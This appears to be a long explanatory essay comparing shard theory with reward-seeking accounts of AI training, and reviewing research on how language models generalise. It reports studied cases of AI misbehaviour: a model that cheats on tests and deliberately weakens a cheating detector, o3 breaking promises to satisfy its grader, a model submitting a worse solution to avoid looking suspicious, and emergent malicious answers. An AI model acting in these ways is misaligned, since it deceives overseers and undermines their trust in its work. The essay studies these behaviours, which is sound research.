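Turner and colleagues then looked inside the network. At each stage, a convolutional network turns its picture into a stack of grids, or channels, whose squares correspond roughly to places in the picture. They found 11 channels, about halfway through the network, that were active where the cheese was. When they raised a single number in one of these channels, the mouse often headed for the matching place in the maze, even with no cheese there, although this worked better for some places than others. They also ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, recorded the difference in its activity, and subtracted that difference from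 its activity as the mouse moved. The mouse then mostly ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

They interpreted the network as having shards because it had two goals, the situation affected which one it pursued, and they could weaken one while leaving the other in place. Neither goal was reward, but this network could not have sought reward in the sense that worries people. It received a picture of a maze and produced a direction to move in, and nothing in its experience could have taught it that a training process existed. The maze experiments are good evidence that reinforcement can produce competing, context-dependent goals, but they can't show what happens in a network that knows about graders, as today's language models do.

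### Narrow training with broad effects

Language models also give some reason to doubt that values stay confined to the contexts in which they were learned. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious answers about 20 percent of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity or recommending something dangerous to a bored user. The original model almost never did this.

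The bad behavior spread beyond programming, which suggests that training did more than attach a bad habit to programming. The insecure code alone was not enough to cause this spread. Another model was trained on answers with the same insecure code, but the user explained that it was for a computer security class, and that model did not become malicious. The two models had practiced nearly the same behavior, but it implied different things about whoever was doing it. One explanation is that training picks out a character that the model has already learned from human writing.

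Context still mattered, since the model gave malicious answers more often when the researchers asked it to answer in a format that looked like code. In another version of the experiment, the training examples contained insecure code only if the request included a certain tag, and the trained model was malicious on unrelated questions only when they included the tag. So the model had tied its behavior to a context, but one that people might not have expected. A shard theorist can fairly add that these models learned by imitating examples and not from rewards.

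Reinforcement can have a similar effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement on tasks where the cheats worked. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a tool for detecting such cheating, it sometimes weakened the tool on purpose. After ordinary safety training on chat conversations, it behaved well in tests that resembled chat but continued to misbehave on longer tasks with tools. This last result fits shard theory well, since the safety training worked mainly in contexts like its own.

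Good behavior can generalize too. OpenAI researchers trained a model by reinforcement on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, and its behavior improved on other kinds of tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI has released for download. The model also improved on subjects left out of the training and became harder to push into playing a harmful character. But Samyani and Jozdien got much weaker results with other models, perhaps because their training data was not good enough for those models or because newer models had less room to improve.

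Broad effects like these don't necessarily contradict shard theory, since a fondness for truth that extends from medicine to law is what people usually mean by a value. But they show that the theory predicts very little until somebody specifies which situations a network treats as similar. The invented finding about sunflowers raised the same problem when the theory is applied to people.

### Inoculation prompting

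Researchers can also change how far a trait spreads by describing the context during training, a method Daniel Tan and colleagues called inoculation prompting in a 2025 paper of that name. In one of their experiments, every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these examples would normally pick up both habits. When the researchers told the model in the training examples that it always speaks Spanish, then left that instruction out after training, it wrote in capitals but mostly in English.

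MacDiarmid and colleagues applied the same idea to their cheating model by changing one line of its instructions to allow cheating on the tasks. The model then cheated more than 99 percent of the time in training, but its misbehavior elsewhere fell by 75 to 90 percent.

The calculation about the rewarded rescue suggests two reasons why this might work. First, the size of a change was proportional to 1 − p, where p was the probability that the woman would have helped anyway. Suppose a model would cheat 10 percent of the time without the instruction and 95 percent of the time with it. The factor is 0.90 without the instruction and 0.05 with it, so a rewarded act of cheating changes the model 18 times less when the instruction is present. Second, the change goes to the weights of features that are present, including the instruction, which is absent later. Tan and colleagues give an explanation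 close to the first reason. They say the instruction makes the trait less surprising, which reduces the pressure from training to alter the model as a whole.

This favors the idea of context-bound values. With the right label, a network can learn a behavior thoroughly and mostly stop showing it when the label is removed, much as a boy who learns to bluff at cards doesn't usually become a liar. A reader's comment on *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* suggests marking all competitive skills training with a special tag, so that a model would not take ruthlessness in those exercises as a guide to how it should behave elsewhere. But the protection is incomplete. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which inoculation prompting still led to undesirable generalization.

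### Testing whether a model follows its grader

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking, which is taking actions that the designers didn't intend but that earn a high reward, from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on the answer. A program in a boat-racing game hacked its reward by going around in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it wasn't seeking reward, because it had no concept of being rewarded. A model can also seek reward without hacking it, for example if it considers faking its test results but does the work honestly because it decides that the grader would catch it.

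The second model is harder to detect, because it behaves faultlessly as long as the grader rewards what the designers want. Højmark, Meinke and their colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, looked for it by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behavior changed too.

One experiment trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, similar to those a model reads in pretraining. The first set described a world in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the second set, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then did the same task. If the model followed the grader, the first copy would favor finishing the task and the second would favor honesty. If it followed the leadership, the pattern would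 be reversed.

Stating the grader's preference in the instructions would have been simpler, but models often identify such a statement as a possible test. In one of the team's examples, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. A reward-seeking model can therefore look loyal in a test it recognizes.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several points in one reinforcement learning run. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise.

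| Stage of the run | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it believed the grader would reward. However, it had broken the promise at close to the same 87 percent rate before it read any documents, so the documents mainly made it more honest when it believed honesty would be rewarded. Both sets of documents made the earlier version lie less, probably because both kept mentioning honesty.

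A model may have learned about honesty in many ways, so the researchers also tested matters of programming style that nobody has much reason to care about, such as the choice between single and double quotation marks. On average over 14 programming tests, later versions sided more with the grader when its supposed preference conflicted with that of users or developers, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the conflict did not involve the grader, so it is unlikely that later versions had simply become more obedient to anyone the documents described.

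Some of the reasoning was explicit. In one example, a user asked for an odd number, but the request also contained data about a grader that rewarded even ones. A late version of o3 gave an even number. The researchers chose this example because it was striking, but on tests meant to elicit such behavior, two o3 versions mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42 percent.

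They also studied gpt-oss-120b, a downloadable OpenAI model. When they reversed its beliefs about what the grader preferred, its behavior shifted toward the supposed preference by an average of 33 percentage points. In a copy trained in reward hacking (cheating on tests), the shift was 86 points. That training had evidently made the model give more weight to graders' preferences even in situations that didn't involve cheating.

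Other developers' models show signs of the same thing. Højmark and colleagues mention an Anthropic report that its Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers to a task without permission. The model then deliberately submitted a worse solution, on the grounds that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment during a training course, using Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement. The effect did not appear. Olmo's reinforcement may have been too short or too uniform to produce reward-seeking, or the original result may depend on something particular to OpenAI's run. The evidence that reward-seeking rises during training therefore comes mostly from a single run, though that run produced a leading model of its time.

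### How a trait spreads

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework intended to measure the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement. The framework addresses questions such as why reinforcement would make a model attend to its grader if no reward ever depended on its doing so.

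The simplest form of this kind of mathematics comes from evolutionary biology. In 1970, George Price published an equation that describes how natural selection changes the average of a trait. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that the equation also holds for a network in training.

Think of all the answers a model might give as a population. Each answer has a probability P and a trait score s. For the trait "reasons about the grader", s is 1 if the answer does so and 0 if it doesn't. The trait's level T is the average of s over all answers, with likelier answers counting for more. One step of training multiplies the probability of each answer by some factor ω, which is above 1 for answers that became likelier and below 1 for the rest. The new level is then the average of ωs, and the change is

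ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s]

where E stands for an average under the old probabilities. Probabilities must still add up to 1 after the step, so the average of ω is 1. We can therefore write E[s] as E[ω]E[s], and the right-hand side becomes the definition of a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

A trait becomes more common if training tends to make the answers that have it more likely, whether or not the trait caused the reward. Price's full equation has a second term for changes in an answer's trait score, s, during a training step. The score can change if s measures activity inside the network. If s depends only on the answer's text, the second term is zero.

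For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the covariance is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of answers that have the trait, and let ω₁ and ω₀ be the average factors for answers with and without it. Then

ΔT = p(1 − p)(ω₁ − ω₀)

Suppose 20 percent of a model's answers reason about the grader, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely. The others must become 0.95 times as likely, so that the probabilities still add up to 1. The difference between the two factors is 0.25, so the share rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.04, from 20 to 24 percent. If none of the answers reason about the grader, the share stays at 0 however useful that reasoning would be, because training cannot reinforce behavior that never occurs.

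Soubki and colleagues call a trait a "hitchhiker" if it spreads in this way without being a target of the reward. The baby's left-leg kick, which happened to accompany a successful grab, was briefly a hitchhiker.

The researchers tested the equation on a small language model with 0.5 billion connections. It answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from a user, and earned a reward only for correct answers. The researchers varied how often the hints were right. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every hint, including wrong ones in a separate test. Agreeing with users earned no reward in itself, but the models were poor at arithmetic, and following the hints during training was more likely to give a correct answer than guessing among four options. The equation closely matched the measured change.

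Price's equation is true by definition, so that match is less impressive than it sounds. The equation correctly describes any change in probabilities but does not predict which answers training will favor. It also does not favor shard theory or its rival, since s can stand for a narrow rule about trash or for a general habit of pleasing graders. Predicting which will spread requires claims about how useful each one is and how fast it improves.

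### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a toy model that adds further assumptions. In the model, a network can approach each task either by reasoning about the reward or by using a local skill, which is specific to that task. Both approaches improve with use and could eventually reach a perfect score. On a single task, reward-seeking can win if it starts out more successful and the local skill doesn't improve too quickly, or if the two start level and reward-seeking improves faster.

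Training on more kinds of task may favor reward seeking over context-bound values because of transfer, the extent to which practice on one task helps with another. If 1,000 training attempts are all on one kind of task, the skill specific to that task can get up to 1,000 rounds of practice. If they are split evenly among 100 kinds, each task-specific skill gets at most 10 rounds, unless it transfers. A habit of working out what the grader is checking is useful for every kind of task, so it could still benefit from all 1,000 attempts.

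In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking took over once there were enough kinds of task, provided that it gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills did. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more kinds of task were needed. The relationship was close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting frequency multiplied the number of kinds needed by about the same amount.

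The essay describes its model as a toy, and some of its assumptions are plainly false. It treats every answer as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that getting better at a task in one way doesn't help with the other. But a model that has guessed what the grader checks still needs the skill to write the program. One reader pointed out that if reward-seeking depends on such local skill, training might just develop the local skill further. Another thought that drives tied to particular contexts might make good strategies easier to notice. A third observed that arithmetic also transfers well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training should favor general abilities and general motives of many kinds, and reward-seeking is only one candidate. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related motives are at least as plausible.

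### What shard theorists can reply

The o3 results count against the simple prediction that reinforced networks won't pursue reward, but perhaps not against the mechanism behind it. The baby in Pope and Turner's example comes to value juice and not reward because he has no concept of reward, but a language model has read a lot about graders and tests before reinforcement begins. If it thinks about the grader and then earns a reward, credit assignment will strengthen that thought. On this reading, shard theory implies that a learner will seek reward if it thinks about reward early and often enough. This is a fair application of the theory, but it would have been more convincing as a prediction made in 2022, before the o3 results.

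A second reply is that reward-seeking may be a shard. Højmark and colleagues say it can depend on context: a model might try to satisfy users in ordinary conversation and think about graders only in tasks that resemble its reinforcement training. They therefore treat it as a property of a model on a particular range of inputs. Yudkowsky (2026) offers some informal support in *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*. He reports from his own use of two leading models that the part that converses, and apologizes for disobeying, didn't seem to be in charge of the part that writes code. He compares the conversing part to the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who sincerely wanted peace and learned of the invasion only hours beforehand. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* calls the score-chasing of current models "somewhat incoherent", but adds that it increasingly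 resembles a family of motives centered on doing well in training and evaluations.

Some researchers who don't start from shard theory now use similar language. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) suggests describing language models by the computations that influence their actions. Particular contexts can activate these computations, and training can strengthen or weaken them. Such computations are very close to shards, and they can describe a model that tries to please its grader as easily as one that solves mazes.

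The second reply is probably right about present models, but it weakens the distinction between context-bound values and reward-seeking. If a shard is active in most of a model's work, the model will behave like a reward-seeker in most of the cases that matter. The claim that values are context-bound also becomes less reassuring as developers use reinforcement on more kinds of task each year. A shard theorist who wants the distinction to matter should predict where reward-seeking will stop. One such prediction is that the gap between the two copies of o3 will shrink steadily as the test becomes less like the training tasks. If the gap were just as large in a conversation about a sick relative, reward-seeking would not be context-bound in any useful sense.

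The evidence and the toy models suggest that a network is likely to form separate context-bound goals if it trains on a few kinds of task, is already good at them, and can't represent the process that scores it. The maze network met at least the first and last of these conditions. Reward-seeking should be more likely when a model knows about graders, can reason before it acts, and trains on many different tasks whose scoring it can guess. It should be even more likely if the grader sometimes rewards things that the instructions forbid, because a model that attends to the grader then does better than one that attends to the instructions. The late versions of o3 came much closer to meeting these conditions than the maze network did. Nobody has yet confirmed this explanation by varying the conditions one at a time in a large model.

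A network that doesn't seek reward could still have bad values. One reader of *Physics of RL* imagined a health assistant that is rewarded according to its user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. The assistant might try to seize control of its reward signal. Or it might come to value steps themselves and force the user to exercise forever, without caring about the signal. Shard theory predicts something more like the second outcome, which would be little better for the user.

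### Whether people fit the same model

People also learn in varied environments. A child goes from home to school to the playground, and an adult changes jobs and cities. If variety favors reward-seeking, we might expect people to become reward-seekers, but mostly they don't seem to.

The toy model can accommodate this because its result doesn't depend on variety alone. A trait has to appear before it can spread, and small children never think about their own reward circuits. By the time they could, they are already good at finding food and making friends, and thinking about dopamine would not make them any better at either. So a motive to seek reward is absent at first and gives no advantage later. A person also can't easily trigger the innate circuits by guessing what they respond to. Sugar tastes sweet whatever a person has worked out about the circuit that responds to it, whereas a network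 that works out what an automatic test checks can often pass it without doing the task.

People behave differently when they can see the grader. Pupils ask whether something will be on the test, and employees learn what their manager notices. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as representing a grader and acting on beliefs about what it rewards, and these cases fit that definition. Other people's approval is useful at home, at school and at work, as is money, and many people come to want both for their own sake. If the model applies to people, a varied life should strengthen general motives like these. Byrnes's approval reward would further strengthen the desire for approval.

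People don't always try to please whoever is grading them. Some pupils won't cheat even when they are sure they would get away with it. A child's graders also disagree with one another. What pleases her friends may annoy her grandmother, so no single strategy for pleasing graders works everywhere. Children may also treat praise as information about what an adult means, as Ho and colleagues' experiments suggest, in which case they would attend more to the purpose of the praise than to the praise itself.

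Researchers could test people much as they tested o3. They could tell two groups of pupils opposite things about what an examiner rewards, have a trusted teacher ask each group for the opposite of what it was told, and measure how far the groups' work differs. If pupils with more years of varied examinations sided more with the examiner, people would fit the reward-seeking model better than shard theorists suppose. If they did not, the most likely reasons would be that a child receives many rewards rather than the single score used in a reinforcement run, that most of these rewards are hidden from her, and that she can earn few of them by working out what a grader wants to see.

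## How the training of language models differs from human learning

Premise 4 is that AI training already resembles human learning in the respects that shape values, or that engineers can make it do so. In 2023, Pope thought the resemblance was close. Other researchers instead think language models seem human because they learned to predict what people write.

### Pope's case that brains and models converged

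On AXRP, Pope described a "startling degree of convergence" between the brain and the best AI systems. He said that in both, most thinking comes from predicting what comes next, and a little reinforcement directs it. Engineers arrived at this combination because it performed well, which Pope takes as a sign that brains work in a similar way. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023), he wrote that human values form by principles not very different from those of deep learning.

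Some of his evidence comes from studies that record activity in the brain's language regions while people read or hear a text, then run the same text through a language model. A simple weighted sum of the model's internal activity predicts the recordings far better than a weighted sum of an untrained model's activity does. In some studies, the predictions were as accurate as the noise in the recordings allowed. This is good evidence that brains and models represent language in similar ways, but it has little bearing on values, since a person making a threat and the person terrified by it can understand it equally well.

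Pope also has a theoretical reason for expecting convergence. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every possible answer, and he sees reinforcement as an efficient way of choosing among the answers likely to earn a high reward. If y is an answer and H means that it earns a high reward, then

P(y | H) = P(H | y) × P(y) / P(H)

Suppose a pretrained model answers a question politely 40 percent of the time and rudely 60 percent of the time. Graders approve of 90 percent of the polite answers and 10 percent of the rude ones. Polite answers then make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.06), or about 86 percent, of the approved answers. Reinforcement moves the model toward that figure without teaching it anything new about politeness. Pope thinks other powerful learning methods will turn out to do much the same thing, even if they look different.

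Pope had also tested OpenAI's models by asking each to imagine that it was considering experimental brain surgery on someone and had simulated the patient's reaction. The simulated patient was delighted, but said they would never have agreed beforehand. Two early models recommended operating on the real person. A later one suggested consulting experts, and GPT-4 cited the drastic change in preferences as a reason to worry. Pope doubted that OpenAI had trained its models on such questions, so he took the improvement as a sign that good judgment was generalizing. But a model that answers a hypothetical question wisely can still act unwisely when it has a task to finish.

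### A comparison item by item

| | A person | A language model in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Target of prediction | Sights, sounds and bodily states | Mostly text, often with images or audio |
| Effect of a prediction | Informs actions, which need separate commands to the muscles | Becomes the model's output directly |
| Source of reward | Innate circuits, and events that have come to predict innate rewards | Ratings by people or other models, and automatic tests |
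| Trigger for reward | Events, bodily states and the person's own thoughts | Mostly the finished output |
| Timing | Prediction and reward together from birth | Mostly prediction first and reward afterward |
| Learning in use | Continues throughout life | Connections normally stay fixed, though the model can use notes and earlier text |
| Amount of experience | One lifetime | Tens of thousands of lifetimes of data |

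In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes argues that language models differ profoundly from people in how prediction affects behavior. A model that learns to expect the letter "a" in some context will also write "a" in that context. A person who hears a word predicts a sound, but to say the word she has to move her larynx, and the brain doesn't simply convert the predicted sound into those movements. People do imitate each other, but Byrnes argues that they do it because they want to, whereas a pretrained model copies without any such motive. For example, a boy may take up skateboarding because someone he admires does it, and avoid it if he despises the skateboarder.

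Comparing rewards is more complicated, because what triggers a reward can differ from what the reward strengthens. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. If the answer passes an automatic test, training strengthens the reasoning too, much as shard theorists think a taste of juice strengthens the baby's thoughts about the kitchen. Pope was referring to this kind of effect when he said that reinforcement of thoughts mostly happens by default. But the test usually checks only the answer, whereas according to Byrnes, a person's reward circuits also respond to thoughts themselves, as when she enjoys imagining a friend's approval.

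In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes gives the example of an engineer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to want to be noticed following rules, but to take no pride in following them when nobody is there. A reward that depended on the robot's thoughts might produce something closer to pride.

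Engineers can build crude rewards based on a language model's internal activity. Pope described researchers who trained a small classifier on this activity to recognize positive sentiment, using just 200 examples, and then used its score to make the model's writing more cheerful. He warned that such classifiers are fragile, and that the highest-scoring text possible would probably be nonsense. Human reward circuits presumably have weaknesses too, but nobody can search through billions of possible thoughts for the one that best exploits them.

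Pope thought the gap in timing was closing. He cited a 2023 paper, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, which described scoring the passages in a model's pretraining text and labeling each as good or bad. The model learned the difference while it learned language, and engineers could later use the "good" label to request good behavior. Pope compared this to a child's reward circuits, which already operate during childhood. Most developers still train in stages, however, so a language model has usually read about cruelty and other human vices before it receives its first reward. A child already dislikes being hurt when she starts to learn what cruelty is.

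Language models learn from far more experience than a person does. Byrnes put it at tens of thousands of lifetimes in a 2026 interview with Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*. The data also differs in kind, because the people in a book don't respond to the reader. Pope thinks the content of experience may matter less than it seems, since people born blind have morals much like everyone else's, even though they lack a whole sense and evolution probably did little to prepare the brain for that. But blind people have the same innate rewards as sighted people, so their example suggests, at most, that values can survive a large change in what a learner perceives if its rewards stay the same. A language model's rewards also differ from a human's.

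### Why shard theorists do not recreate childhoods

Filan was puzzled that Pope's research looked nothing like raising an AI as a child. Pope was working on software to compare a model before and after training and report any unexpected change, such as a new interest in geese. Pope answered that training was already so close to human learning that making it closer would help little. The refinements he could think of seemed either unimportant or likely to emerge anyway as models grew. Researchers outside the large companies also couldn't afford to experiment on training at anything like the scale of a brain.

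Pope also thought that some features of the brain would make an AI less safe. A person can think about moral philosophy alone, decide to become a utilitarian, and give no outward sign of it. GPT-4's connections, by contrast, changed only when engineers deliberately trained it on inputs and outputs that they could read. Pope considered this an advantage worth keeping.

This is sensible engineering, but it conflicts with Pope's reason for copying the human process, which was that nobody can list everything that matters about human values. Private reflection might be one of the ways people extend their values to new cases. Someone who leaves it out because it looks dangerous is again relying on a list of what matters. Readable training data also gives less protection than Pope hoped. OpenAI could read everything o3 wrote in training, but researchers had to run a special experiment to find out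 how closely the model was following its grader.

### What has changed since 2023

Pope described the role of reinforcement learning in these models as "a little bit of RL on top", which is now out of date. Willison (2025) quotes a review of the year by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, who describes reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards as a major new stage of training, in which a program automatically checks a model's answers to problems in subjects like mathematics and programming. Models learn to break problems into steps and to go back when an approach fails, without anyone showing them how.

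The larger quantity of reinforcement makes models more like people in one way, since people's reward circuits are active all day. But a model's rewards now come increasingly from correct proofs and working programs, while a baby's come from milk, warmth and faces. If rewards shape values, this difference counts against premise 4 more than the quantity of reinforcement counts in its favor.

Byrnes argues that even the new stage contributes little to what a model can do. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, he says, and comparatively little into changing connections. To illustrate this, he guesses at a model's chance of producing a correct proof of a difficult theorem:

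- 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training
- 0.1 percent after pretraining
- 1 percent after training on ratings
- 30 percent after training on automatic tests

Pretraining multiplies the chance by 10⁴⁷, ratings by 10, and tests by 30. These are 47, 1 and about 1.5 factors of ten, so by that count pretraining accounts for roughly 95 percent of the improvement.

The numbers are invented, and even accurate numbers would measure ability, not motive. A model needs very little information to learn "do whatever passes the test" compared with the vast amount it needs to learn chemistry, but that small lesson could determine how it uses its knowledge of chemistry. Pretraining can therefore supply nearly all of a model's knowledge without settling its values.

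### Human-likeness from imitation

A rival explanation of why models seem human doesn't depend on premise 4. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah of Anthropic observe that the training of language models is quite unlike human learning, yet the resulting assistants are strikingly human-like. They suggest that this is because the models learned to simulate people.

A language model might be trained on a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, unaware that he wants it himself. To continue the story well, the model has to keep track of what Linda believes and what David wants. On one account, pretraining on a huge number of documents teaches the model to simulate a huge number of characters, or personas. Post-training then picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. The model would then resemble us because it imitates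 the products of human learning, which it could do without having learned as we do.

One version of the idea treats each training example as evidence about who is speaking. In one experiment, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later said that the United States had 38 states, which was true in the late nineteenth century. Suppose the model initially gives odds of 1 to 999 that the Assistant is a nineteenth-century character. If such a character would use an archaic name 90 percent of the time, and a modern character would do so 1 percent of the time, each archaic name multiplies the odds by 90. The probability of a nineteenth-century speaker is about 8 percent after one example and 89 percent after two. The model doesn't have to be trained on the number of states, because that belief is part of the character. Marks and colleagues think this version is probably too strong if taken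 literally, because training can also teach a model new things.

The same reasoning applies to models that learn about a character from descriptions rather than examples. Researchers trained a model on many statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, but on no examples of Pangolin's responses. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German.

Language models sometimes say things that they must have picked up from human writing. When someone asked a Claude model why humans crave sugar, it wrote about "our ancestors". Another Claude, which was running a vending machine business, told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Neither model could have learned to describe itself this way from experience, as a child does. Stronger evidence comes from a test in which researchers began Claude Opus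 4's private reasoning for it with some words about a secret goal. It continued with "making paperclips", the standard example in stories about AI taking over the world. As Marks and colleagues argue, post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips.

Studies of models' internal activity also provide evidence. Researchers found a pattern of activity in GPT-4o that strongly controls the broad misbehavior caused by narrow training. The same pattern appears when the model processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Another team identified a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from less assistant-like characters. This direction existed before post-training, when it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

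### How complete the persona account is

Marks and colleagues don't know whether the Assistant's character explains everything an AI assistant does. At one extreme, the network might have its own goals and use the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network might have no goals, like the laws of physics, and every goal would belong to a character.

One experiment counts against the view that a trained model only predicts text. Researchers wrote a user message that promised the model one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss. Heads meant calculating a probability with dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete it. The model wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent of the time. Over many versions of the test, the pretrained model it was built from gave each result a probability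 of around 50 percent. The Assistant's preferences had apparently affected text that was supposed to be the user's. The network itself may have acquired those preferences, or the Assistant character's traits may have affected the network's other predictions.

Post-training also creates some internal features that pretraining did not, but in one study they made up less than 1 percent of the total. The true share may be higher, because features borrowed from human characters are probably easier for researchers to recognize.

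Models also make mistakes no person would make, such as saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, which is another difficulty for the theory. Marks and colleagues compare the model to a novelist who wrongly believes that water boils at 50°C and writes a character who believes it too. This reasonably explains errors in arithmetic, but if every nonhuman behavior can count as a bad imitation of a human one, the theory becomes as hard to refute as the shard theorist's explanation of the sunflowers.

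The account by Marks and colleagues may also become less accurate as models are trained with more reinforcement learning. Networks that began with random connections have learned to play chess at a superhuman level by reinforcement alone, so a network can pursue a goal without imitating anyone. Marks and colleagues had the intuitive impression that their account did not become worse at predicting behavior during 2025, when post-training expanded greatly.

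If imitation explains the likeness, changing the text should change the values even when the rewards stay the same. In a 2026 study cited by Marks and colleagues, Tice and colleagues found that it did to some extent. Adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of well-behaved AI improved its behavior. To show that a human-like process is enough by itself to produce human-like values, researchers would need a network that receives human-like rewards but is never trained on human writing. Cannell's simulated worlds could provide one, as long as the agents weren't pretrained on human text.

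### Values that people also get from language

Like language models, people imitate the products of human learning. A child can learn about loyalty and betrayal from stories long before anyone betrays her. If *Computational anatomy of human values* is right that people pick up most of their values as concepts from language, pretraining repeats a substantial part of how people learn them. The dispute between Pope and the persona account is then partly about how much of human learning consists of absorbing what other people have said.

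A child who hears a story about a wicked stepmother takes a side, because she connects cruelty with pain and fear she has felt and wants to be the sort of person her parents admire. A language model in pretraining has to predict the stepmother's next remark as accurately as the heroine's, and its training doesn't reward preferring either character. Post-training later favors one kind of character over the other. The model may end up with an excellent understanding of kindness, but with only a comparatively small amount of training, and no innate drive, to keep the Assistant kind.

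### Byrnes's argument that the likeness is borrowed

Byrnes agrees that language models get their human-like motives by imitation. But in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI powerful enough to surpass humans, will lose these motives or never have them.

Byrnes argues that an AI that founded a successful company could not have done it by acting at random, so something must explain how it found the right actions. He believes only two explanations work in practice. The AI may have learned to do what skilled people do, in which case it tends to pick up their decency along with their skill. Otherwise it is a consequentialist, meaning it looks for whatever actions bring about a result.

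Byrnes argues that consequentialists, which choose actions for their results, are ruthless unless someone designs them not to be, because they will use any method that works. One program that learned to play Tetris avoided losing by pausing the game forever. A powerful AI with the goal of making someone happy might drug them, and an AI punished for lying might learn only to avoid getting caught.

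A learner without social drives would not gain human-like values just by watching people. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes imagines such a learner seeing a man called Ahmed queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream, but this gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants some, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets his. Evolution gave people drives such as approval reward, which make them want to fit in. A language model can behave like Ahmed without these drives because it copies him directly.

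Byrnes then describes how training could erode what a model has copied. Suppose that after pretraining, 60 percent of a model's behavior is nice and stays nice, 3 percent is nice until betrayal is advantageous, and 37 percent is grumpy or incoherent. Human raters can get rid of the grumpy or incoherent behavior but can't tell the other two kinds apart, so the proportions become about 95 percent and 5 percent. Automatic tests then reward success however the model achieves it, which favors the treacherous behavior. Byrnes presents this process in a diagram without numbers, and supports the last step partly with users' reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

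Byrnes's prediction about superintelligence rests on a thought experiment. Over thousands of years, people invented language, science and industry with no one to copy. Byrnes doubts that millions of language models in a sealed box could do the same. Models now prove new theorems, but he means whole fields of knowledge built on other new fields, with no human text to guide them. To do that, the models would have to keep changing their connections, and something would have to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes thinks it would have to judge ideas by their results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from people would matter less and less. If language models can't do this, he expects engineers to invent another kind of AI that can, one that would not have learned by imitating people.

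### What optimists reply

In the discussion of the 2026 essay, Victor Levoso pointed out that people pursue results too, and most of them aren't ruthless about it. A model built on imitating people might pursue results in the same way, with human-like goals. Levoso also asked why a model couldn't imitate the process by which people invent things. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate a person today, and the same person after a month of studying an advanced branch of mathematics, but it can't imitate the learning in between, at least not well enough to learn a subject that nobody has written about.

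Another commenter suggested that developers could keep training a model's character for as long as it went on learning. Let P be the amount of pretraining, C the amount of later learning, and f the fraction of later learning that goes into character. If all training counts equally, the share that favors human-like motives is

s = (P + fC) / (P + C)

With P at 100, C at 900 and no character training, s is 10 percent and falls toward zero as C grows. If a fifth of the later learning goes into character, s is 28 percent and stays above 20 percent as C grows. The commenter thought it more likely than not that character would last, partly because people also interpret new experiences in light of their existing values.

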